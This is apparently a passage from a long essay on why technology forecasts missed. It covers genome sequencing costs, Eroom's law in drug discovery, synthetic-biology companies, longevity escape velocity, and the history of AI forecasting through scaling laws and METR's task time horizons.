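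DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives the institute's figures as about $95 million per genome in September 2001 and $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold drop, or a halving roughly every fourteen months. Sequencing companies quote even lower prices. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, put the price at about $200, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a "$60 genome" in October 2026.

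| Year | Cost of a human genome | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | DataHub, from NHGRI data |
| Early 2008 | $3 million | DataHub, from NHGRI data |
| 2010 | $20,000 | Illumina |
| 2015 | $1,000 | Illumina |
| 2022 | $500 | DataHub, from NHGRI data |
| 2025 | $200 | Illumina |
| 2026 | $60 | Ultima Genomics |

(The companies' prices may not cover the same things as the institute's costs, so small differences between rows mean little.)

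Drug discovery, unlike DNA sequencing, became more expensive. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then at the investment research firm Sanford Bernstein, and his colleagues described a trend they called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. That is about 6.7 halvings, so an inflation-adjusted dollar of research bought about a hundredth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950, which Scannell confirmed in a later chapter for the OECD.

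The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research has stayed low in recent years. In a personal blog post, *Talking About Eroom's Law*, tlint101 found about 0.4 from 2012 to 2015 and a small rise afterwards. The 16 largest drug companies spent $159 billion on research in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*. US regulators approved 46 novel drugs that year, according to Food and Drug Administration figures cited by Charles River Laboratories. Even if those 16 companies had discovered all 46, they would have spent about $3.5 billion on each.

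Cheap sequencing had little time to stop the decline by 2010. A drug often takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to approval, so researchers had started on most of the drugs approved in 2010 when a genome still cost millions. But other tools had improved much earlier. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, and drug discovery still became less efficient.

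### The Beatles problem

Scannell and his colleagues called one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. If every new pop song had to be better than the Beatles, all the Beatles' songs were free, and nobody ever got tired of them, few musicians could make a living. Drug companies face a similar problem because old drugs still work after their patents expire. A new drug for high blood pressure has to compete with good pills that cost pennies a day.

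Proving that a drug is slightly better than a good existing one is also expensive. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so a drug with half the advantage over the existing treatment needs about four times as many patients.

So companies move to diseases that lack good treatments, such as Alzheimer's. These diseases often lack good treatments because they're hard to study. To test an antibiotic, researchers can infect a mouse and see whether the drug saves it, and a drug that kills bacteria in a mouse has a good chance of killing them in a person. But mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's. Researchers have engineered mice that develop some of the same brain deposits, and many drugs that helped those mice have failed in people.

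A common explanation of Eroom's law is that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, object that this can be circular, because often the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that companies are finding fewer of them. They suggest, more specifically, that good laboratory and animal tests led to good drugs, which left researchers with the diseases that had bad tests. Those tests stayed in use because the diseases remained uncured.

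### Why screening more compounds helps so little

Predictive validity is how well a laboratory or animal test ranks treatments by how effective they would be in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance.

A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company tests 10,000 compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. But part of that score is luck. To estimate how good the compound is in patients, multiply its score by the predictive validity of the test. If that is 0.5, the winner should be about 1.93 standard deviations better than the average compound:

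0.5 × 3.85 ≈ 1.93

Now suppose the company buys robots that can test a million compounds, but the robots use a simpler test with a predictive validity of 0.4. The top score rises to about 4.86, and the expected quality of the winner is:

0.4 × 4.86 ≈ 1.94

The company has screened a hundred times as many compounds and gained almost nothing, because the highest score in a group rises very slowly as the group gets larger. The tallest of a million men, for example, is typically only about seven centimetres taller than the tallest of ten thousand. A drop in predictive validity, however, reduces the value of the entire score.

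Scannell and Bosley used a fuller version, in which a compound counts as a success only if it meets a final standard. Across much of the range they examined, changing predictive validity by 0.1 had a larger effect than screening ten times as many candidates. They also studied the use of several tests in a row. In the examples below, one candidate in ten meets the final standard, and each test passes only candidates whose scores would put them in the top tenth of an unfiltered group.

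| Predictive validity of each test | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 4 | About 739 |

One very good test therefore beats three fairly good ones. It misses fewer good candidates and lets through a smaller share of bad ones.

More screening helps when a test is already good. Most people working in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice, if they could measure it at all, whereas a manager can easily count how many compounds the robots tested. Scannell and Bosley think this encouraged companies to buy faster tests without knowing whether they were worse. A common fast test checks whether a compound sticks to one isolated protein, but it can't show whether that protein matters much in the disease.

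This shows that a small fall in predictive validity could account for Eroom's law, but it doesn't show that validity fell. Researchers usually can't tell how well a test predicts success in patients until many drugs have gone through trials, and nobody has a record of average predictive validity since 1950. Scannell and Bosley call their explanation a hypothesis, but it fits some odd facts. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers found many important drugs while trying relatively few compounds, which they often tested in people early on. Practising doctors still discover new uses for old drugs, although they have only about 1,000 approved molecules to work with.

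### Many genes with small effects

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that virtually every human ailment, "except perhaps trauma", has some genetic basis. This is true, but for most common diseases that basis is a very large number of small influences.

Faults in both copies of a single gene cause cystic fibrosis. Serious single-gene diseases are usually rare, because people who fall ill in childhood have historically had fewer children to inherit the faulty gene. Natural selection is much weaker against a variant that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack at 60, so thousands of such variants can become common. Heart disease also depends on cholesterol, blood pressure, clotting, appetite and many other factors, each affected by many genes.

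Collins knew this in 1999. In the same lecture, he called it a "formidable task" to disentangle the genetics of diabetes, heart disease and most common cancers, which involve lifestyle, environment and "the small effects of many genes". Yet John's test results came from only a few genes per disease. If a variant raises a person's risk from 10% to 11%, a doctor can do little with that information.

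Even a disease linked to a single gene can be hard to predict from a genetic test. Collins's lecture discusses hereditary haemochromatosis, in which the body absorbs too much iron. It affects about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, and doctors can treat it by removing blood. One mutation causes most cases, but some people with it suffer severe organ damage while others have no detectable symptoms, and doctors couldn't tell from the test which to expect.

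A drug can have a large effect even when variants in or near the gene it acts on have small ones. Statins often cut harmful cholesterol by a third or more, although common variants near the gene for the enzyme they block change cholesterol only slightly. Studies of common diseases can therefore point to good drug targets, but they also point to hundreds of other genes, and researchers have to work out which of these a drug could safely change.

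### The upturn after 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding just as the data behind it ended. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, describe later research that dates the turning point to 2010. US regulators approved 60% more new drugs from 2010 to 2019 than in the decade before, according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Annual approvals peaked at 59 in 2018.

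Genetics probably contributed to the upturn. Scannell and Bosley attribute it to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases with strong, simple genetic causes, where a laboratory can reproduce the genetic fault and doctors can identify the right patients. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs with human genetic evidence behind their targets were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval as drugs without it. If 8% of drugs without such evidence succeed, about 21% of drugs with it would, and the other 79% would still fail.

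The best example of a genetic discovery leading to a medicine began in 2003, when researchers found that certain mutations in a gene called *PCSK9* cause very high cholesterol. Others soon found that people whose copies of the gene worked poorly had low cholesterol and less heart disease, which suggested that a drug blocking the gene's protein would have similar effects. Companies developed antibodies that block the protein, and the first two reached the US market in 2015, twelve years after the 2003 discovery.

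Gene therapy took longer. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, and a volunteer's death in 1999 set the field back badly. The first gene therapy for an inherited disease reached the US market in 2017, and a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits patients' own cells followed in 2023. The messenger RNA vaccines of 2020 also came after about thirty years of work. These successes suggest that many of the genome forecasters correctly predicted what was possible, and that their main mistake was expecting it too soon.

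However, the upturn is smaller than it looks from the number of approvals. Scannell points out that the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Profits are also concentrated in a few products. Deloitte, a consultancy, projected an average return of 7.0% on late-stage research at 20 large companies in 2025, but the median was 4.0%, because a few companies with new obesity drugs raised the average.

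Those obesity drugs partly fulfil Kurzweil's forecast that people would soon be able to eat freely without gaining weight. Powerful weight-loss drugs reached the US market in 2021, far closer to the date Kurzweil gave than to James Watson's. But they work mainly by reducing appetite, and they came from decades of research on gut hormones, not from cheap sequencing.

### Are trials the real problem?

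Some people think the main problem comes after researchers find a promising drug. According to a 2021 essay in Undark, Eroom's law is partly due to inefficiencies in how companies develop drugs and governments regulate them. If this is right, simpler rules and cheaper trials would help more than better laboratory tests.

The covid vaccines are good evidence for this view. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days. Faster discovery, whether through sequencing or AI, could have saved at most those two days. Regulators authorised the vaccine in December, and nearly all of the eleven months in between went on testing and manufacturing, even though governments were spending billions to speed things up.

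Approval standards have also become stricter. Before 1962, American companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked. When experts later reviewed the drugs approved from 1938 to 1962, they judged about three in ten ineffective. Part of the high productivity of the 1950s therefore came from approving drugs that shouldn't have been on sale.

But the effects of expensive trials and poor predictions multiply. Suppose it costs $200 million to test a drug in people and one drug in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $2 billion. A company could bring this down to $1 billion by halving the cost of testing or doubling the success rate. Scannell and Bosley report that failures account for most of the cost of an approved drug, and that candidates now fail in trials more often than in the 1970s. Higher trial prices can't explain the higher failure rate by themselves, though stricter regulators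 might explain some of it.

Cheaper trials would also make it easier to predict which drugs will work. Tests in people predict patients' responses better than tests in mice, so if companies could safely run small human trials early and at low cost, they could rely less on bad animal tests. Researchers did roughly this in the middle of the twentieth century, with far weaker protection for the people involved. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of the hundredfold fall in productivity came from trials and how much from discovery, but both probably contributed a great deal.

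### What a cheaper genome can save

People who expected cheap sequencing to bring cheap medicines mistook an input measure, such as cost per genome, for an outcome measure, such as the number of effective medicines. Improving a tool improves the outcome only if the tool was what limited progress.

For a while, the cost of sequencing did hold researchers back. Reading the genomes of 10,000 people would have cost $950 billion at the 2001 price. By 2015 it cost about $10 million, and large genetic studies became practical. Ultima's price would lower that to $600,000, but the saving of about $9.4 million is less than 0.3% of the $3.5 billion that the largest companies spent per approved drug in 2025. Free sequencing would save only another $600,000.

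The number of drugs in development is another input measure that people can mistake for progress. It rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, and then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026. Annual approvals grew more slowly, from 20 in 2005 to 46 in 2025. Approvals are a better measure because a drug has to work in patients before it counts, but a treatment for a few hundred people counts the same as one for millions.

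## What became of forecasts of engineered organisms and much longer lives?

Some forecasters thought cheap DNA technology would soon let engineers program living cells much as they program computers. Engineered cells now make some useful products, but the best-known companies selling that vision went bankrupt or changed their business. Other forecasters thought the technology would help doctors learn to repair ageing bodies faster than they wear out. Life expectancy in western Europe was still rising just before the covid pandemic, but at about half the rate of the 1990s.

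### Carlson's curves

In 2000 Rob Carlson, a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, wanted to forecast biotechnology several decades ahead. Nobody had collected the data he needed, so he telephoned laboratories and searched technical notes to find out how much DNA a person could read or write in a day, and at what cost. Carlson (2022) recalled that a journal reviewer objected to his results because the reviewer knew of no data showing that sequencing was improving exponentially. The paper came out in 2003, Kurzweil began citing it, and his plots became known as "Carlson curves".

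These are some of his prices for one base, or letter, of DNA:

| Year | Reading | Writing, in short strands | Writing, in whole genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $0.05 | $0.15 | $4.00 |
| 2006 | $0.00075 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 2009 | $0.000008 | $0.08 | $0.39 |
| 2012 | $0.0000016 | $0.06 | $0.20 |

Over these nine years, the price of reading DNA fell about 31,000-fold, but the price of writing genes fell only 20-fold. Gene-writing prices kept falling, to two cents a base in 2017.

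Carlson thinks people often compare his curves with Moore's law too casually. Each generation of chips needs more transistors, so chipmakers could always sell more transistors. But a company that has found the right DNA sequence needs only one copy, because its cells will make the rest. Customers did order more DNA as it got cheaper, but the price fell about as fast as orders grew. As far as Carlson could tell, the industry's total revenue hardly grew in ten years, and many DNA-writing companies went bankrupt or were absorbed by others.

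Carlson was cautious from early on. In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005), he wrote that the plots were not a quantitative prediction and that he was not suggesting a Moore's law for biology. In his update on synthesis.cc, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), he wrote that nobody had released new performance figures for DNA-writing machines since 2008.

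### Why standard parts didn't behave

Even when DNA is cheap to write, biologists still have to know which sequence to write. Synthetic biologists hoped to solve this problem with standard parts, like the components an electronics engineer orders from a catalogue. A registry that started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected thousands of these parts, called BioBricks. One common type is the promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how strongly a cell uses the gene next to it.

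*Measuring the activity of BioBrick promoters using an in vivo reference standard* (2009) explains that BioBricks were standardized only in how they joined together, so engineers couldn't reliably predict what a combination would do. The researchers found that even the measured strength of a single promoter varied with the conditions and the instrument. Comparing each promoter with a reference promoter removed about half of this variation.

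Unlike an electronic component, which mostly affects the things it is wired to, a genetic part shares a cell with thousands of natural genes and competes with them for ribosomes and energy, so a very active part can weaken all the others. The same part can also behave differently elsewhere in the genome or when the cell grows at a different speed. Evolution can then eliminate engineered circuits, because a cell with a mutation that breaks its circuit saves energy, grows faster, and may leave more descendants than the cells that still work.

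*Contextualizing context for synthetic biology* (2012) concluded that biologists could not yet map all these interactions, though it described them as finite and said designers could probably learn to allow for them. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* (2019) still warned that a part moved to another species will probably work differently, and that even strains of one species vary a lot. *Contextual dependencies expand the re-usability of genetic inverters* (2021) called fine-tuning a circuit for a new host "still a major task".

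Unreliable parts weakened the feedback loop that investors hoped for, in which each project would add to a shared library and make the next one cheaper. Even the student teams who were supposed to build from the registry reused surprisingly few of its parts, according to *Standards not that standard* (2015).

### Three companies

Amyris began in 2003 with yeast that its founders had engineered to make the main ingredient of a malaria drug. It then altered yeast to turn sugar into farnesene, an oil that can be made into diesel, and sold shares to the public in 2010. It had forecast 40 to 50 million litres of farnesene for 2012, but dropped that target in February 2012. The yeast could not make the oil cheaply enough to compete with petroleum. Amyris moved into cosmetics and fragrances, which sell for far more per litre. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2023.

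Zymergen, which used robots and machine learning to engineer microbes, raised about $500 million when it went public in April 2021. Less than four months later it announced that its first product, a film for folding screens, would bring in no revenue that year. Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value in a day. Ginkgo Bioworks bought it in 2022 for about $300 million in shares, and Zymergen filed for bankruptcy in October 2023.

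Ginkgo Bioworks had the purest version of the vision. It designed cells for other companies and expected to improve with every project. Jason Kelly, its chief executive and co-founder, was the lead author of the 2009 paper on measuring promoters. Investors valued the company at about $15 billion when it went public in 2021. In November 2024 it still called itself "the leading platform for cell programming and biosecurity" (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2024). In February 2026 it announced that it would focus on automated laboratories and dispose of its biosecurity business (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026).

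That August, Ginkgo Bioworks reported quarterly revenue of $20 million, down 48% from a year earlier, and a loss of $57 million from continuing operations. It had $302 million in cash and securities, enough for a little over two years at the rate it expected to spend in 2026. But its new business has customers, including a US national laboratory that is paying for a $47 million robotic lab.

Engineered cells have succeeded elsewhere. Since 2017, doctors have treated some blood cancers with patients' own immune cells, altered to attack the cancer. Modified yeast makes the ingredient that gives one brand of meatless burger its bloody taste. Amyris's yeast for making a malaria drug ingredient also worked, and the drug company Sanofi began large-scale production with it in 2013, but the price of the plant-grown ingredient then fell and Sanofi sold the factory. Each product took years of work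 on one kind of cell for one purpose, which is very different from programming a computer.

### Outrunning old age

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Its best-known advocate is Aubrey de Grey, who was then at Cambridge University. As de Grey explained in *Escape Velocity* (2004), at the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10% with each birthday. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, the two changes would roughly cancel:

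1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99

Someone would then be slightly less likely to die at 81 than at 80. De Grey, reviewing a book by economists, complained that they had not considered death rates falling by more than 2% a year.

Most researchers hoped to slow ageing, for example with drugs that imitate the effects of eating less. De Grey wanted to let the damage that comes with ageing happen and then repair it. He sorted the damage into seven kinds and proposed a therapy for each. The kinds included lost cells, harmful cells that fail to die, and junk that builds up inside and between cells.

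The repairs wouldn't have to be perfect. If the first therapies lengthened healthy life by 30%, patients would gain about 20 years, during which scientists could develop the next therapies. De Grey therefore thought that, if progress kept up, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

This argument holds only if every later round of research succeeds on time. The longest recorded life is 122 years, so nobody knows what goes wrong in a body at 140. Researchers would have to find out and fix it while their first patients were approaching that age.

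De Grey's nearest milestone was to triple the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan. A mouse that would normally die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. He gave this a high probability within ten years if funders provided perhaps $100 million a year. He thought human therapies were at least 25 years away and could take 100.

By the mid-2020s no laboratory had reported such mice. His foundation never had close to $100 million a year, so he could say, as the nanofactory's designers did, that nobody had tested the forecast. Researchers in Germany reported one of the better recent results in 2025, when two drugs together lengthened mouse lives by about 30%, but they had started treatment when the mice were young adults.

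### The 2005 challenge

De Grey called his plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. In 2005 the magazine *Technology Review* offered $20,000, half of it from a foundation de Grey had set up, to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Live Science reported in 2006 that five teams had entered and three had met the terms. The five judges, who included the genome scientist Craig Venter, decided that none of the three had succeeded, but that SENS's supporters hadn't made a compelling case either. They judged the entry by the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues the most eloquent. The magazine gave that team its half of the prize money, $10,000, and de Grey's foundation objected that the team had lost and should get nothing.

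In their reply, *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006), the team complained that none of the judges was an expert on ageing. They also accused de Grey of misrepresenting evidence, including mouse data he had cited when playing down the role in ageing of changes to the chemical tags that switch genes on and off. De Grey said the data suggested that these changes slow down with age. Estep's team pointed out that the changes kept increasing at every age measured in the normal mice, and levelled off only in a mutant strain.

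This is a serious objection, because de Grey's plan depends on his list of damage being complete. If it leaves out something important, patients will die of that instead. But the team admitted that an untested plan is extremely difficult to prove wrong. The terms of the challenge made their task harder, since a proposal can be worth debating and still have very little chance of working.

### Eight times faster by 2035

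Kurzweil is much more definite about the date than de Grey was. In an essay for The Economist, quoted by NAB Amplify, he estimated that scientific advances now add six to seven weeks a year to the life expectancy of a typical American or Briton. He expects people who look after their health and use new therapies to reach escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, once AI has mastered cell biology.

A year has 52 weeks, so the rate would have to rise about eightfold, which takes three doublings. Counting from 2024, when Kurzweil made the forecast, it would have to double every 20 months to meet the early date, or every three years and eight months to meet the late one. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said people already get back "about four months a year", in which case the rate would need to rise only threefold.

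The lower figure fits the data better. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, life expectancy at birth rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19 it was rising by 55 days a year for men and 35 for women, or about six and a half weeks on average. The rate had roughly halved, whereas Kurzweil had forecast that it would multiply by eight.

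### Is there a ceiling?

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, predicted with colleagues that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024 they checked the forecast against ten long-lived populations and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They concluded that radical life extension, which they defined as a gain of about 0.3 years per calendar year, was implausible this century. Even that rate would be less than a third of the one year per calendar year needed for escape velocity.

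In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky calculates that a cure for cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, and that curing every fatal disease would bring it to about 90. The gain from curing cancer is so small because, by de Grey's 10% rule, the risk of death rises about 10% with each year of age. Halving everyone's risk would give an 80-year-old the risk of a 73-year-old, and so add about seven years. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in many rich countries, and removing a quarter of the risk offsets about three years of ageing, since 0.75 × 1.1³ is almost exactly 1.

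Forecasts of a ceiling on life expectancy have also been poor. The World Economic Forum (2021) cites research by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who found that the limits leading demographers proposed between 1928 and 1990 lasted an average of five years before some population passed them. Bonnet and colleagues found that life expectancy in the longest-lived regions kept rising fairly steadily, by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women, and that the slowdown was mostly in regions that were already behind.

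In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) found that life expectancy in the leading countries rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. On that trend, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six methods, the researchers forecast a smaller gain of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born from 1939 to 2000, with life expectancy staying below 100 for all of them.

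More than half of this slowdown comes from smaller gains in preventing deaths before age five, which are now so rare that few are left to prevent. In Switzerland, the forecast gains from people over 60 are almost as large as before. One source of extra years is therefore running out, but this is little evidence either way about whether a treatment for ageing itself would work.

Olshansky agrees that such a treatment could change his forecast, which assumes that people keep ageing as they do now. He and de Grey both think that curing diseases one at a time can't lead to very long lives, so they agree more than their dispute suggests. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century Still Seems Foolish* makes the advocates' case that companies were by then working on ageing directly, although none of their therapies had reached patients widely.

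Early trials have had modest results. A year-long trial published in 2025 tested low doses of rapamycin, a drug that reliably lengthens the lives of mice. The drug had no significant effect on deep abdominal fat, the trial's main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. Another trial reported that year found that three years of omega-3 supplements slowed ageing by about three to four months, as measured by chemical tags on DNA. These tags don't measure lifespan directly, and nobody knows how well they predict it.

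### Waiting for the results

A lifespan experiment takes about three years in mice but could take three decades in people who start treatment at 60, and the drug would probably be out of date before the trial ended. Although Andrade and colleagues stopped tracking exact ages at 85, they had complete records only for people born by 1938.

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. The bet will be settled in 2150. Escape velocity would be detectable sooner, because death rates would start to fall by around 10% a year. But Kurzweil limits his forecast to diligent people who use new therapies, so in 2036 he could still say that national statistics covered the wrong group.

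The long wait before the forecasts can be tested helps explain why the field kept its followers. De Grey's range for human therapies runs from 2029 to 2104, and his missed date for mice was conditional on funding. The forecast also has personal appeal. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, and some of the field's richest backers are old enough to have a stake in it.

Investors also had more ordinary reasons to keep funding research on ageing. Altos Labs, a company trying to make old cells behave like young ones, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Its investors could profit without anyone living to 150, because a drug that delayed heart disease or dementia by a few years would sell extremely well. In contrast, people trying to build an assembler had hardly anything to sell before they finished it. Olshansky himself wants more research on slowing ageing, and cites an estimate that one extra year of healthy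 life would be worth at least $38 trillion.

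## Why did AI forecasts grow after their own early failures?

AI forecasters were missing their predicted dates long before anyone forecast a molecular assembler. In 1957 the American researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. AI forecasts then fell out of favour twice in three decades. Unlike nanotechnology forecasts, they have since recovered, mostly because AI researchers found a method that kept improving as they spent more on it and that earned money before it was finished.

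### Two collapses

In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as saying it would take three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

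They had some reason for confidence. Early programs had proved theorems in logic and solved algebra problems written in English. But many of these programs worked by searching through possible solutions, and the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, a ten-step problem has ten billion possible solutions, and a computer that checks a million a second can check them all in under three hours. A twenty-step problem would take the same computer about three million years.

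The mathematician James Lighthill emphasized the "combinatorial explosion" in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British funders then stopped funding AI research at most universities. The US military's research agency cut its AI spending around the same time.

Companies revived the field in the 1980s with expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Some of these systems saved their owners a lot of money. But someone had to write and maintain every rule, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. For years afterwards, many researchers avoided calling their work "AI".

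In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest funders, though the forecaster may have retired by then. The experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs and those in predictions whose dates had already passed, so on their record alone, AI forecasters in 2012 deserved no more trust than Drexler did.

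### A method that improved with computing power

That same year, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a contest to label photographs. They used a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, researchers give it an example, measure how wrong its answer is, and nudge each weight in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. They repeat this with many more examples. The Toronto network's error rate was about 15%, and the runner-up's was 26%.

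The idea of a neural network dated from the 1950s, and the main changes since then were more training examples and faster chips. Nobody had to write rules for recognising a cat, so the method avoided the most laborious part of building expert systems. Other researchers soon applied it to speech, translation and the board game Go. An improvement in training neural networks often helps with many tasks at once, unlike an improvement in one nanoscale product.

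In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, measured how networks that predict the next word of a text improve with size. They used a score called loss, which is high when the network gives the actual next word a low probability. If the network and its training data grow in the right proportions, the loss falls with the amount of computation, C, roughly as

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

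Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. This improvement is small, but it stayed consistent as computation grew by a factor of many millions, so a company could estimate how much a larger network would improve before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

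These "scaling laws" are observed regularities, and researchers have had to correct them. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that companies had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's new network, with 70 billion weights and far more training text, beat its earlier one with 280 billion while using about the same computation. People also can't tell from a network's loss which jobs it will be able to do. But nobody trying to build an assembler had even this kind of regularity to plan with, and the Nanofactory Collaboration could not have told a funder what ten times the budget would buy.

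### Short experiments and early customers

The Toronto team trained its network in five to six days. At that pace, a researcher could run about 300 experiments, one after another, in the five years of Moriarty's first grant. Drug developers can wait more than a decade for one result. The largest AI training runs now last months, but researchers test most ideas on small networks first, and the scaling laws help them guess which results will carry over to larger ones.

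The team also used two graphics cards made for video games. Gamers had paid for years of improvements in graphics chips, which also happened to suit neural networks very well. AI researchers therefore got their first set of tools almost free, while people who wanted to build a molecular assembler had to invent theirs.

Customers then began paying for the AI itself. Neural networks improved speech recognition on phones, online translation and the choice of which advertisement to show. These products were useful without coming close to human-level intelligence. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Amyris needed its yeast to compete with petroleum on price before it could sell fuel, but an AI company can sell a model that is wrong fairly often, as long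 as checking its work takes less time than doing it.

### Measuring the length of a task

For decades the best trend in AI forecasting was the price of computing. In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a trend that instead measured what AI systems could do. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI model then tries each task six times.

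Longer tasks are generally harder for the models too. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

p is the chance that the model succeeds, and t is the time the task takes a person. A better model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. That value of t is the model's "50% time horizon".

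This number measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. The models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

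GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is a 600-fold increase, or just over nine doublings. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, which means about tenfold growth in a year.

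Some recent forecasts, unlike Simon's, have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, when the longest horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative".

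She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. At one doubling every four months, going from the low end to the high end would take more than a year. By May 2026, METR was calling all its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### What the critics found

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take humans two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. For 29% of the tasks, the human time was an expert's estimate, because METR couldn't get enough valid timings.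 Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, found that errors in the human task times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

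A more damaging criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The agents therefore had a roughly even chance of success on tasks of a few hours, while METR's measure gives the same chance on tasks that take a person a week.

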